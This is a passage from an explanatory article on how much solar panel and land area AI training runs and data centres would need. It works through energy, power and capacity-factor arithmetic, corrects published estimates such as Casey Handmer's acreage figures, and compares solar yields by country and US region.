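# How much solar-panel area AI computing needs, and whether power supply limits its growth

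## Energy, power, sunlight and computation

Training a large language model and running it for users takes buildings full of processors, and the largest of these sites can now draw more power than a city. Companies, governments and researchers disagree about whether the electricity supply will limit AI's growth. One way to gauge the demand is to calculate how much solar-panel area would meet it. This involves working out the energy a computation needs, dividing it by the time available to get the average power, and finding how many square metres of panel would supply that power. The calculation takes only multiplication and division, but it is easy to get wrong, mostly because it involves pairs of quantities that sound alike: energy and power, operations and operations per second, and a panel's rated output and its output over a year.

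### Energy and power

The standard unit of energy is the joule. Power is the rate at which something uses or supplies energy, and it is measured in watts, where one watt is one joule per second. Life Itself's *The balance sheet*, an online copy of a chapter by the British physicist David MacKay, compares energy to the volume of water in a glass and power to the flow from the tap. A toaster draws one kilowatt, so it uses one kilowatt-hour (kWh), or 3.6 million joules, in an hour and 24 kWh in a day. An amount of energy measured in watt-hours can be used over any length of time. For example, a million toasters use a gigawatt-hour in one hour, and a thousand toasters use the same amount in a thousand hours.

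Annual electricity use can be converted to average power in the same way. Data centres worldwide used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, billions of kilowatt-hours) in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* from the International Energy Agency (IEA). Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average draw of about 55 gigawatts. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* puts the 2024 figure at around 415 TWh. Data centres used about 1.7% of the world's electricity in 2025, based on the total of 28,600 TWh in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). That share covers every kind of data centre, including those that host websites and company records. For AI alone, Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, gives only a range of tens of gigawatts worldwide by the middle of 2026.

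The largest single site is a campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon and the AI company Anthropic share. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) that the site's computing equipment could draw about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026, compared with an average of about 800 megawatts for the city of San Diego. Epoch AI works from satellite images, permits and chip counts, and about four in five of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The figure is the most the equipment can draw, and a site does not always run at full capacity.

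### Counting computation

Computing is measured by a total and a rate, much like energy and power. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. The number of FLOP measures how much work a computation takes, and FLOP/s, the number of operations per second, measures how fast a machine does it. Ostrovsky puts a recent frontier training run, the process that produces one of the most capable models, at around 10^26 FLOP. If everyone on Earth did one operation a second, that would take about 400 million years. A cluster of chips that sustained 10^19 FLOP/s would finish in 10^7 seconds, a little under four months.

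The electricity a computation needs depends on the machine's computing efficiency, which is the number of operations it performs per joule, or equivalently its FLOP/s divided by its watts. Any efficiency figure should be reported with its number format, because a chip performs more operations per joule on 8-bit numbers than on 16-bit ones. It should also be labelled as either a peak from the specification sheet or a rate sustained on real work, which is usually much lower. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) gives 45–55% of theoretical throughput as typical for clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing.

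A training run ends, so its energy use can be totalled. In a published calculation, Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, used about 310 gigawatt-hours. The calculation starts with 246 million hours of running time on Nvidia's H100 chips, each drawing at most 700 watts. Multiplying by 2.03 adds the other hardware in the servers and the network, and multiplying by 1.2 adds cooling and power conversion. The total is then multiplied by about three quarters because chips in training draw less than their maximum power on average. The number of chip-hours is the weakest input because it relies on rather vague public statements by xAI.

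The power draw implied by that total depends on how long the run lasted. Spread over a hundred days, 310 gigawatt-hours is about 130 megawatts, and over a full year it is 35. The solar array would shrink in the same proportion, so a figure for the panel area needed to train a model means little without the duration of the run.

The energy used to serve users, by contrast, has to be given as a rate, because the requests do not stop. Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot takes about 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. A service that answered a billion such messages a day would account for 25 megawatts around the clock. The rate also depends on what people ask for. The IEA notes that video generation, long reasoning and agentic tasks (those in which a model works through many steps by itself) can use hundreds or thousands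 of times more energy per request than simple text.

Litowitz and colleagues describe training as a burst and inference, the running of a finished model, as a flow. They estimate that inference used 60–70% of AI electricity in 2024. The distinction between burst and flow holds for one model but is weaker across a whole company. Ostrovsky reports that developers spend many times as much computation on experiments and abandoned models as on the final run. Chips that finish one job can also start another, so a data centre's load on the grid is more or less continuous whether it is used for training or inference.

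### From a panel's label to dependable power

A photovoltaic panel turns light directly into electricity. Its output depends on irradiance, the power of the sunlight falling on each square metre, which changes by the minute. Manufacturers therefore rate panels under fixed laboratory conditions, which UL's *Standard Test Conditions* lists as 1,000 watts of light per square metre, a cell temperature of 25°C and no wind. The rated output of a whole array is its nameplate capacity. In full sun, an array usually produces slightly less than this, because its cells run much hotter than 25°C and hot cells produce less.

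The solar power chapter of MacKay's book describes two Californians near Santa Cruz who own 120 panels of 300 watts each, for a nameplate capacity of 36 kilowatts. Peak output is 30.5 kilowatts after losses in converting the panels' direct current (DC) to the alternating current (AC) of household wiring. Average output over day, night and seasons is 5 kilowatts.

Capacity factor is the average output over a year divided by the nameplate capacity. For this roof, it is 5 kilowatts divided by 36 kilowatts DC, or 14%. Using the AC rating of 30.5 kilowatts instead gives 16%. American statistics on large solar farms generally use the AC rating. For example, *U.S. Utility-Scale Solar* (2025), an annual survey from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL), covers ground-mounted projects above 5 megawatts AC. Among the farms in PV Tech's *Utility-scale PV surges onward in the United States*, AC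 capacity factors ranged from 12% to 35%, with a median of 25%. Multiplying an AC capacity factor by a DC nameplate capacity overestimates the electricity produced.

A panel's capacity factor falls short of 100% mostly because of night, cloud and low sun. The performance ratio measures the other losses, as the share of the panel's rated yield for the sunlight it receives that is left after heat, dust, wiring and conversion. If sunlight averages 200 watts per square metre over the year, a fifth of the test value, a panel rated at 1,000 watts would average 200 watts without these losses. If it actually averages 160 watts, its performance ratio is 0.8 and its capacity factor is 16%.

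A solar farm also needs land for roads, equipment and gaps that keep one row of panels from shading the next. The ground coverage ratio is panel area divided by the land area of the farm. *Sustainable Energy* (MacKay, 2010), a magazine article that condenses the book, gives about 20 watts per square metre for panels on British roofs and about 5 for panels in the British countryside with gaps between them. If the gaps explained all of that difference, the ground coverage ratio would be 0.25. The second figure is the land power density, the average electric power per square metre of land, which is used to work out how much area a solar farm would cover on a map.

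Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the use of its computing equipment alone. Epoch AI assumes a value of about 1.2 at peak for the giant cloud companies and 1.4 for others, so New Carlisle's 1,037 megawatts of equipment would need roughly 1,240 megawatts in total. Computing equipment includes more than the chips, so a data centre can have a low PUE even when much of its power goes to other hardware. In the Grok 4 estimate, GPUs use only about 41% of the electricity, other computing hardware uses 42%, and cooling and power conversion use 17%.

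All of these ratios use average power, but a data centre needs firm power, which is available at all hours, including nights and cloudy weeks. A solar farm that averages 100 megawatts over a year delivers none at midnight. Ostrovsky points out that present battery systems discharge after a few hours, so they can cover an evening much more easily than an overcast week. Plants that burn fuel also need some spare capacity. The IEA calculates that a data centre with its own gas generators must build 30% to 70% more capacity than it uses to have a reliable supply, so a 100-megawatt load needs 130 to 170 megawatts of generating capacity.

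### Why convert computing into area

Sunlight is by far the largest continuous flow of energy on Earth. Do the Math's *Wind Fights Solar; Triangle Wins* gives about 1,370 watts per square metre at the top of the atmosphere, for a surface that faces the Sun. Clouds, air and ground reflect 30% of this, the atmosphere absorbs about 20%, and the ground and oceans absorb the remaining half. The Earth's surface has four times the area of the disc that intercepts sunlight, so the average square metre of the surface absorbs about 170 watts, and the whole surface absorbs roughly 87,000 terawatts. Total human energy use was about 13 terawatts at the time of Do the Math's comparison. It has risen since but is still far below the flow of sunlight. The world's electricity use averaged 3.3 terawatts in 2025.

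Area is also easier to picture than a gigawatt, because most people can imagine a square ten kilometres on a side and compare it with a desert or the farmland around a town. Comparing areas also shows how much less land a data centre takes up than the solar panels that would power it. Epoch AI measured the campus of OpenAI's Stargate data centre at Abilene, Texas, at 3.5 square kilometres, including substations but not distant power plants. With about 824 megawatts of computing equipment there in November 2026, the site can use about 235 watts per square metre, more than ten times what MacKay's British roof panels supply.

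MacKay (2008) popularised this kind of calculation in *Sustainable Energy*, where he examined whether renewable sources could supply all the energy Britain uses. He complained that people called both the resource and the consumption "huge" without comparing them. He therefore compared consumption with conceivable production in kilowatt-hours per day per person, using deliberately rough numbers. For sources that occupy land, he used watts per square metre. Britain consumed about 1.25 watts per square metre of its territory and solar farms would yield about 5, so solar farms alone would have to cover a quarter of the country to match that consumption. MacKay concluded that any renewable source that makes an appreciable contribution has to be "country-sized".

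Litowitz and colleagues apply the method to AI. They compare the number of tokens consumed (the word fragments that a language model reads or writes) with the number that the available electricity could produce. For 2024, they estimate consumption of about 125 tokens per person per day and a capacity of 44,500, and infer that the supply of hardware, not energy, was the constraint.

That inference is shaky. The capacity figure comes from the roughly 65 TWh that AI in the United States actually consumed in 2024. By the paper's estimate of energy per token, the tokens in use would account for less than 1% of that electricity. Training takes 30–40% by the paper's figures, which still leaves most of the gap. Either the token count or the energy per token is far too low, or the electricity went to work that the balance sheet omits. The gap is better evidence of a problem with the inputs than of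 spare power, and the same caution applies to any panel area calculated from a chain of rough estimates.

### Three questions behind one number

People use the area figure to argue about at least three different things.

The most local question is whether a particular project is feasible. A developer with a site in mind needs enough land nearby, a measured record of sunlight, and a plan for supplying power at night. The yearly average works as a first filter, ruling out projects that lack the land. The developer of any remaining project still has to design the storage and backup, which may determine whether it is feasible.

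Whether power will slow AI this decade depends on how quickly supply can be added, and hardly at all on the total area of the world's deserts. The IEA lists grid connections, gas turbines and high-bandwidth memory for AI chips among the current bottlenecks, and judges that such shortages have made the most aggressive near-term growth less likely. Ostrovsky is less worried about the United States, arguing that energy costs little compared with chips, so companies that can pay for the chips will probably find a way to pay for the power. Both could be right, because a company that can pay for a turbine may still have to wait for it.

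Physics sets the planetary ceiling, which is how much computation could run if people devoted a large part of the Earth's sunlight to it. MacKay's method suits this question best because he set cost and public consent aside until he knew what was physically conceivable. The answer depends on which land is counted. Turner (2016), writing for Project Syndicate, estimated that powering the entire world with solar energy would take 0.5–1% of global land. He called this "reassuringly trivial", but added that the difficulty varies greatly between countries with population density. For densely populated Britain, MacKay's figure was a quarter of the country's land.

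## From a computation to an area of solar panels, step by step

Four divisions turn a computation into an area of solar panels. Two of them work out its electricity use, and the other two work out how much panel and land would supply that electricity:

- Energy (joules) = operations ÷ computing efficiency (FLOP per joule)
- Average power (watts) = energy ÷ time allowed (seconds)
- Panel area (square metres) = average power ÷ (irradiance × panel efficiency × performance ratio)
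- Land area (square metres) = panel area ÷ ground coverage ratio

The bracket in the formula for panel area is the average electric power that one square metre of panel produces. With sunlight averaging 200 watts per square metre, a panel efficiency of 25% and a performance ratio of 0.8, that is 40 watts. Fairly sunny parts of the United States get about 200 watts of sunlight per square metre. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) models the cost of powering AI sites across the country. Two of its locations, a dry one in Colorado and a fog-prone one in northern California, each receive roughly 5 kilowatt-hours per square metre per day, or 208 watts averaged over 24 hours. The 25% efficiency is optimistic, since few commercial panels reach it.

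### Where the overheads enter

The calculation needs PUE only if the computing efficiency covers just the electricity that the computing equipment uses. Multiplying the energy by PUE then adds cooling and power conversion. If the efficiency already covers the whole building, multiplying by PUE counts them twice. For example, equipment that performs 1.3 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, in a building with a PUE of 1.3, performs 10^12 FLOP for each joule the building draws. The calculation can use 1.3 × 10^12 and multiply the energy by PUE, or use 10^12 and leave PUE out.

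Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, counts cooling twice when estimating how much machine computation a civilisation's energy could support. Sharma adopts 10^12 FLOP per joule for 2026, and explains that this is well below the chips' peak partly because of cooling. To estimate the AI computing done in 2024, Sharma then divides the power of the world's data centres by a PUE of 1.3 and applies the same efficiency to the result. This deducts cooling a second time and lowers the estimate by 23%. The error matters little there, because Sharma's figure for AI's share of data-centre work ranges from 5% to 30%. In a calculation of panel area, the same error would add 30% to the answer.

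### A training run of 10^27 operations

A training run of 10^27 FLOP would be about three times the size that Sharma estimates for frontier runs in 2026. On hardware that sustains 10^12 FLOP per joule with all overheads included, it would need 10^15 joules. A gigawatt-hour is 3.6 × 10^12 joules, so this is 278 gigawatt-hours, a little less than the estimate for Grok 4.

If the run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, its average power is 116 megawatts. At 40 watts per square metre, that takes 2.9 square kilometres of panel. With a ground coverage ratio of 0.3, each square metre of land yields 12 watts and the solar farm covers about 10 square kilometres. Bolinger and Bolinger (2022), in *Land Requirements for Utility-Scale PV*, measured the median annual output per acre of American solar farms, and their results work out at a similar 11 to 13 watts per square metre of land.

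The area changes with the time allowed, although the energy stays at 278 gigawatt-hours throughout:

| Time allowed | Average power | Panel area | Land area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 1,157 MW | 29 km² | 96 km² |
| 100 days | 116 MW | 2.9 km² | 9.6 km² |
| 1 year | 32 MW | 0.79 km² | 2.6 km² |

The product of panel area and time is fixed for the run. A square metre of panel that averages 40 watts delivers 350 kilowatt-hours in a year, enough for about 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP. The run uses as much energy as 0.79 square kilometres of panel delivers in a year, whether a small array supplies it slowly or a large one supplies it quickly.

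Chip supply limits how short a run can be. Finishing in 10 days takes ten times as many chips as finishing in 100, and developers rarely have that many to spare. A run of a few months also depends on the sunlight in those months, so an array sized on the yearly average would fall short from November to February across most of the northern hemisphere.

The panels also outlast the run. Newkirk and colleagues assume a life of 25 years, with output falling by 1% in the first year and 0.55% in each later year. Over that life, 2.9 square kilometres of panels could power about 85 runs of this size, one after another. Attributing the whole area to a single model makes sense only if the panels go unused afterwards.

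### A data centre that draws one gigawatt

The panel area for a data centre that runs all year follows directly from its power draw, so the calculation needs no duration. A site that draws 1 gigawatt continuously needs 25 square kilometres of panel at 40 watts per square metre. At 12 watts per square metre of land, the solar farm would cover 83 square kilometres (about 20,600 acres), or a square nine kilometres on a side. At 10^12 FLOP per joule, the site would perform 10^21 FLOP/s. The whole site would finish the 10^27 FLOP run in under 12 days and use the same 278 gigawatt-hours.

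The area depends on whether "1 gigawatt" measures the power used by the whole data centre or only by its computing equipment. Epoch AI's figures cover only the computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.2, each gigawatt it lists therefore means 1.2 gigawatts for the whole data centre, which needs 30 square kilometres of panels and 100 square kilometres of land.

The solar array's yearly output has to match the facility's average power draw, while the wiring and power converters have to handle the peak. Newkirk and colleagues put the average draw of a computing node (a server with its AI chips, memory and network links) at 70–80% of the manufacturer's rating during large training runs. Their model facility with 100,000 GPUs has a design load of about 131 megawatts, which allows for cooling in hot weather and a 5% margin, but its computing equipment averages only about 91 megawatts. Sizing the array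 for the design load would exaggerate the panel area.

### Casey Handmer's two figures

Casey Handmer, who founded Terraform Industries to make synthetic fuel with solar power, has published two of the best-known estimates of the area AI needs. In 2024 he estimated that a 1-gigawatt data centre would need 20,000 acres, almost all of it for solar panels. He later halved that to 10 acres per megawatt, or 10,000 acres per gigawatt, in *China is killing the US on energy*, a conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

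Handmer explained the smaller figure by starting with solar arrays in Texas, which average about 25% of their rated output. A 1-megawatt load therefore needs 4 megawatts of panels, which he put at about 4 acres. To keep the data centre running 99.99% of the time, he added 24 hours of battery storage and multiplied the array by 2.5 to get through the winter. That makes 10 megawatts of panels on 10 acres. He said a large site could probably cut these numbers by 10–20%.

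The weak step in Handmer's estimate is the assumption that a megawatt of panels takes one acre. A square metre of 25%-efficient panel is rated at 250 watts, so a megawatt takes 4,000 square metres, and an acre is 4,047. The 10 acres therefore cover only the panels, laid edge to edge with no gaps between rows and no roads. On the farms that Bolinger and Bolinger measured, a megawatt of panels took 2.9 acres on fixed mounts and 4.2 acres on mounts that turn to follow the Sun. At those densities, Handmer's 10 megawatts of panels would occupy 29 to 42 acres. Those farms opened by 2019, when panels were less efficient, so a new farm might need about a quarter less land.

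Handmer did not show how he reached 20,000 acres, but several sets of assumptions would produce it. One is the same 10 gigawatts of panels with gaps between the rows, at a ground coverage ratio of 0.5. Another is twice as many panels packed edge to edge, which would fit his 2024 remark that solar power and batteries were becoming cheap enough to build with double redundancy. He could also have used a rule of thumb from SEIA, the American solar industry's trade association, of 5 to 7 acres per megawatt. At 5 acres per megawatt, 4 gigawatts of panels would take up 20,000 acres, but that would be enough only for the yearly average, without the extra panels for winter.

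The larger figure is the better estimate of land for a site that only has to generate as much electricity as it uses over the year, since it is close to the 20,600 acres calculated above. Both figures are probably too low for a site that runs on solar panels and batteries alone.

Most of the extra panels are needed for winter. Vernon explains in *How to Make Off Grid Data Centers Affordable* that on the gloomiest days, the array has to power the data center and charge the batteries for the night. Patel told Handmer that Vernon estimates generators supplying about 10% of the power in winter could cut the number of panels by 60%. That would reduce Handmer's 10 megawatts of panels to 4 megawatts, the amount the yearly average requires.

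A published design with some gas backup needs more land. *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers to Deliver Scalable Power via Offgrid AI* (Reinhardt, 2025) describes a 500-megawatt site that gets 90% of its electricity from solar panels and 10% from gas. The design comes from an earlier study by Kyle Baranko and colleagues. Its solar farms cover 19.7 square miles, which is 25 acres per megawatt of load and not much less than the area of Manhattan. At the density of Sun-tracking farms, that land would hold about 6 megawatts of panels for each megawatt of load. Reinhardt's count of roughly 5 million panels agrees with this if each is rated at about 600 watts, which is normal for a large modern panel.

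| Estimate, per megawatt of load | Panels (MW) | Acres per MW of panels | Total acres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handmer to Patel | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Yearly average only, SEIA's lower figure | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Reinhardt, with 10% gas | about 6 | 4.2 | 25 |
| Handmer's array on fixed mounts, as measured | 10 | 2.9 | 29 |
| Handmer's array on tracking mounts, as measured | 10 | 4.2 | 42 |

### Which inputs move the answer most

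Every input multiplies or divides the result, so a 10% change in any one of them changes the area by about 10%. The inputs differ in how far they could plausibly vary. The rough ranges below are for a training run for which only the number of operations is known.

| Input | Plausible range | Effect on land area |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | 1 month to 1 year | 12-fold |
| Sustained computing efficiency | 10^12 to 10^13 FLOP per joule | 10-fold |
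| Irradiance | 100 to 250 W/m² | 2.5-fold |
| Extra panels for winter | none to 2.5 times the average need | 2.5-fold |
| Ground coverage ratio | 0.25 to 0.50 | 2-fold |
| PUE | 1.1 to 1.5 | 1.4-fold |
| Panel efficiency | 19% to 25% | 1.3-fold |
| Performance ratio | 0.75 to 0.90 | 1.2-fold |

The time allowed and the extra panels are design choices, so a calculation should state them rather than treat them as uncertainties. The range for computing efficiency is the one Sharma gives for recent Nvidia systems serving finished models. It affects the required area more than everything to do with sunlight, so a better estimate of the chips' efficiency is more useful than a more precise figure for the irradiance at a site.

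If the errors are independent, the other six ranges combine to give a spread of about 14-fold between the low and high ends. To calculate this, take the logarithm of each range's high-to-low ratio, square the logarithms, add the squares and take the square root, then convert the result back from a logarithm. This is fairer than multiplying the six ranges together, which gives a spread of more than a hundredfold but requires every input to be at its extreme at the same time.

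The panel area is much less uncertain when a data centre's total power is known, because the estimate no longer depends on computing efficiency or PUE. The highest estimate is then a little over three times the lowest. Once the developer has picked a location with reliable sunlight records, it is about twice the lowest, and most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the spacing of the rows.

### Common errors

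Mistaking a panel's peak output for its average is probably the most common error in news coverage. Dataconomy's *xAI plans 30MW solar farm for Colossus in Memphis* (2025) reports that xAI planned an 88-acre solar farm next to its Colossus data centre that would produce about 30 megawatts, or around 10% of the site's estimated consumption. Thirty megawatts on 88 acres is 0.34 megawatts per acre, almost exactly the rated capacity per acre of American solar farms with fixed mounts, so the 30 megawatts must be the farm's peak rating. Such a farm would average 4 to 6 megawatts over the year.

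Epoch AI estimates that the computing equipment at Colossus 1 uses 340 megawatts, so the solar farm's actual share of that power is between 1% and 2%. The farm would need roughly 600 acres to average 30 megawatts. Solar panels stood next to the building by June 2026.

*Solar Synergy* (2025), an academic paper on solar power for data centres, also gives panel area as land area. It puts 613 panels of 1.98 by 0.99 metres "on an area of 1200m²", which is the area of the panels alone. On fixed mounts with a normal ground coverage ratio of 0.4 to 0.5, they would need 2,400 to 3,000 square metres of ground.

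The output per panel looks wrong as well. The paper gives each square metre a peak of 443 watts at noon and 2.464 kilowatt-hours over the day, but a 20%-efficient panel in full sun produces about 200 watts per square metre. The calculation seems to count all the sunlight the panels absorb as electricity. The data centre in the example uses 2.94 megawatt-hours, apparently per day, or an average of about 120 kilowatts. At an average of 40 watts per square metre of panel, it would need about 3,100 square metres of panels. At 12 watts per square metre of land, it would need about 10,000 square metres of land.

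Panel area is sometimes the right measure. Litowitz and colleagues recount how the climate scientist Raymond Pierrehumbert answered a claim in 2009 that dark solar panels would heat the planet. He calculated that 53,000 square kilometres of solar cells could supply the world's electricity and would warm the Earth by only about 0.006°C. He was right to leave out the gaps between rows, because they don't affect how much heat the cells give off. Converting his figure to land area requires dividing it by the ground coverage ratio, which gives about 177,000 square kilometres at a ratio of 0.3.

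A solar farm may occupy only part of the land its developer leases. At Copper Mountain 3 in Nevada, Bolinger and Bolinger found that the arrays occupied 945 acres of a 1,375-acre lease. Their densities count only the ground that the arrays and nearby equipment take up, so a developer who has to lease a whole parcel may need considerably more land.

Using a chip's peak speed instead of its sustained speed makes the calculated area too small. Sharma lists a peak of about 4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule for Nvidia's B200 chip on 16-bit numbers. Substituting that for 10^12 in the training example shrinks the array from 2.9 square kilometres to 0.7. The peak for 4-bit numbers, about 4 × 10^13, would shrink it to 0.07, roughly ten football pitches. Neither peak accounts for cooling or the time chips spend waiting for data, and most training does not run on 4-bit numbers.

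Hardware failures widen the gap between peak and sustained speed. According to Litowitz and colleagues, a training cluster of 3,000 GPUs has a hardware failure about every ten hours, and saving progress and restarting add around 30% to the running time. A cluster that runs at half its peak speed while working therefore averages less than 40% of peak over the whole run, and it still draws power during the interruptions.

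Confusing kilowatts with kilowatt-hours can make an answer wrong by any amount. A news report on the New Carlisle campus in Indiana said that the data centre could use "17.7 megawatts a year". A megawatt is already a rate, so the phrase has no clear meaning. The report also compared the campus with half of Indiana's 2.8 million households. At 12 megawatt-hours each, those households use about 17 million megawatt-hours a year, so the intended figure was almost certainly 17.7 million megawatt-hours a year, an average of 2 gigawatts. Supplying that would take almost 170 square kilometres of solar farm, compared with 1.5 square kilometres for 17.7 megawatts.

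Running a calculation backwards catches many of these mistakes. In *Solar Synergy*, one square metre of panel supplies 2.464 of the 2,940 kilowatt-hours the data centre requires. The paper gives this share as 8.38%, but it is actually 0.08%. At 8.38%, 12 square metres of panel would be enough to run the data centre, yet the same page calls for 1,200.

### Scale, cost and nights

Reinhardt cites an estimate that American AI will need 100 gigawatts of new power by 2030. Solar farms that meet this load on average over a year would cover about 8,300 square kilometres, or 3% of Nevada. With Handmer's level of overbuilding and the land densities of existing farms, they would cover 4% to 6%. An error of a factor of two or three would not change the conclusion that the United States has enough land, but it could change the conclusion for a small, densely populated country.

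Land is a small part of the total cost, even when the solar panels need a large area. Handmer guessed that 50,000 acres in Texas would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, compared with about $250 billion for the 5 gigawatts of GPUs that the land would power. Newkirk and colleagues also found that land is a negligible part of the cost of solar electricity with storage. Land prices would have to rise sixfold for land to cost as much as operating and maintaining the batteries.

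The formulas also leave out construction time. The "time allowed" is how long the computation runs, which starts only after the power plant is built. Newkirk and colleagues assume that a solar farm with batteries takes two years to build and a gas plant at least 40 months, not counting any extra wait for turbines. Both periods are longer than the training run in the example, so a company with enough land could still miss its deadline.

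Calculations based on average sunlight don't account for nights or long cloudy spells, and the cloudy spells add more to the cost. The Colorado and California sites in the study by Newkirk and colleagues receive almost the same sunlight over a year, so the formulas give them the same panel area. But electricity from solar panels and batteries would cost $0.21 per kilowatt-hour at the Colorado site and $0.61 at the California site, because the worst five days of the year are much darker in California.

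## What sunlight records and existing solar farms show

A solar farm with an average output of 1 gigawatt would cover about 83 square kilometres in a fairly sunny part of the United States. Weather records, laboratory tests and satellite images of working solar farms show how that area changes with the location, the panels and the spacing of the rows.

### Yield by country

The Global Solar Atlas, which Solargis built for the World Bank, maps sunlight and expected solar output on a grid of about one kilometre. *Global Photovoltaic Power Potential by Country* (Suri, Betak and colleagues, 2020) uses the atlas to compare countries by yield, the electricity an array delivers for each kilowatt of its nameplate capacity. Yield is more useful than irradiance for sizing an array because it accounts for losses from heat, dust and shading. These yields are for panels fixed at the best angle for each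 site. A kilowatt of panels running at its full rating for a full day would deliver 24 kilowatt-hours, so a yield of 4.8 kilowatt-hours a day is a DC capacity factor of 20%.

Average solar yield varies less between countries than their climates might lead you to expect. Namibia has the highest, at only about twice that of Ireland, which has the lowest. About 93% of people live in countries that average between 3 and 5 kilowatt-hours a day.

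The table below converts yields into land area, assuming 87 watts of nameplate capacity per square metre, the median for American solar farms with fixed mounts. Niger's yield comes from Solargis' *Seasonality and socioeconomics*, and the other rows use the ranges in which Suri and colleagues place each country. The last two columns depend only on latitude. They give the height of the noon Sun on the shortest day of the year, and the sunlight flat ground would receive that day without air or clouds, as a share of the longest day's.

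| Country (place used for latitude) | Average daily yield, kWh per kW | Land for 1 GW average | Noon Sun, shortest day | Shortest day's sunlight ÷ longest day's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niger (Niamey, 13.5°N) | 4.84 | 57 km² | 53° | 72% |
| Chile (Atacama, 23°S) | above 4.5 | under 62 km² | 44° | 56% |
| United States (Phoenix, 33°N) | 3.5–4.5 | 62–79 km² | 33° | 40% |
| China (Dunhuang, 40°N) | 3.5–4.5 | 62–79 km² | 26° | 30% |
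| Ecuador (Quito, on the equator) | below 3.5 | over 79 km² | 66° | 100% |
| Britain (London, 51.5°N) | below 3.5 | over 79 km² | 15° | 15% |

National averages hide large differences within a country. The Atacama is sunnier than most of Chile, and the Arizona desert is sunnier than most of the United States, so a solar farm in either desert would need less land than the table shows.

Suri and colleagues also estimate that Mexico could generate all the electricity it uses in a year, about 270 TWh, on around 0.1% of its territory. Mexico covers 1.96 million square kilometres, so that is roughly 16 watts per square metre of land. The percentage is rounded, but the result is plausible because Mexico is sunnier than the United States, where working solar farms average 11 to 13 watts per square metre.

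### Latitude, cloud and heat

Latitude alone is a poor guide to solar output. Ecuador, on the equator, yields less than 3.5 kilowatt-hours a day, while Mongolia, as far north as France, yields more than 4.5. Suri and colleagues call it a common myth that latitude is the main influence. They note that the usual decline in output away from the equator holds in Europe but reverses in parts of East Asia.

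Latitude matters because it sets the height of the Sun. When the Sun is 15° above the horizon, as it is at noon in London in late December, a square metre of flat ground intercepts only about a quarter of the light it would with the Sun overhead. The light also passes through almost four times as much air. Tilting a panel towards the Sun makes up for the low angle but doesn't shorten the light's path through the air. Without an atmosphere, a south-facing panel in London, tilted at an angle equal to the latitude, would collect 84% as much sunlight on the shortest day as on the longest. Most of such a panel's shortfall in a British winter therefore comes from the long path through the air and from cloud.

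Ecuador's yield is low because of cloud, which also lowers output across much of the equatorial belt. Airborne particles, including pollution, reduce sunlight in India and parts of China. Thin air at high altitude lets more light through, which raises output in the Andes and the Himalayan region.

A silicon panel typically loses 0.3% to 0.4% of its output for each degree its cells are above 25°C, so cells at 60°C produce 10% to 14% less than they would at 25°C. Many of the sunniest places are hot, and cold air makes up for some of the weaker sunlight in places like Mongolia, so yield varies less between countries than sunlight does. *Solar PV Power Potential is Greatest Over Croplands* (Adeh, Good and colleagues, 2019) ranked types of land by solar potential, including the effect of local climate on cell temperature. Croplands came first, so some of the best land for panels is already farmed.

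### How winter can set the size of an array

An owner who can trade electricity with a grid can size an array for the average sunlight over the year, but an off-grid array has to be large enough for the darkest part of the year.

Suri and colleagues measure the seasonal swing by dividing the best month's output by the worst month's. The resulting index tends to be low in sunny countries. In 150 countries, home to 86% of the world's people, the index averages below 2 and the yield is above 3.5 kilowatt-hours a day.

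The index gives a rough idea of how many extra panels winter requires. If monthly output rises and falls evenly around the yearly average, the array has to be (1 + index) ÷ 2 times as large as the average suggests. For an index of 2 that is 1.5 times, and for an index of 5 it is 3 times.

As an illustration, a desert site might yield 4.5 kilowatt-hours a day with an index of 1.5, and a northern site 3.0 with an index of 5. At the average yearly yield, a 1-gigawatt load would need 62 square kilometres of fixed-mount farm in the desert and 92 in the north, about 50% more. In the worst month, the yield falls to 3.6 kilowatt-hours a day in the desert and 1.0 in the north. Meeting the load in that month would take 77 square kilometres in the desert and about 280 in the north, or 3.6 times as much.

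Even a monthly figure averages bright days with dark ones, so it still understates what an off-grid site needs.

### Differences within the United States

American data allow a closer comparison because they cover sunlight, output and land for the same kind of farm. *Utility-Scale PV*, from the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR, formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, or NREL), sorts American land into ten classes by irradiance and estimates a first-year AC capacity factor for each. The land figures below combine the capacity factors for five of those classes with a density of 0.18 megawatts AC per acre, the median that Bolinger and Bolinger measured for farms with tracking mounts.

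| Irradiance (W/m²) | AC capacity factor | Average output per m² of land | Land for 1 GW average |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 240 | 33.5% | 14.9 W | 67 km² |
| 208–219 | 29.4% | 13.1 W | 76 km² |
| 188–198 | 26.5% | 11.8 W | 85 km² |
| 167–177 | 24.1% | 10.7 W | 93 km² |
| below 156 | 21.1% | 9.4 W | 107 km² |

Moving from the dimmest class to the brightest reduces the land needed by 37%. The brightest class covers about 286,000 square kilometres, so a developer who can build anywhere has plenty of such land to choose from.

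Working farms do somewhat worse than these estimates. LBNL reports measured capacity factors averaging 17% in the least sunny regions and 31% in the sunniest. At 31%, the area needed in the sunniest regions rises from 67 to 73 square kilometres. Some of the gap probably comes from older farms with fixed mounts. Some also comes from curtailment, which is when a farm has to hold back power that the grid cannot take. LBNL counts only the electricity that farms deliver, so a data centre that could use the curtailed power would get more from the same panels.

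Curtailment may not explain everything, though. LBNL compared each farm's first-year output with its modelled output, and recently built farms did worse than older ones. A developer who relies on modelled output alone should therefore allow some margin.

### Panel efficiency

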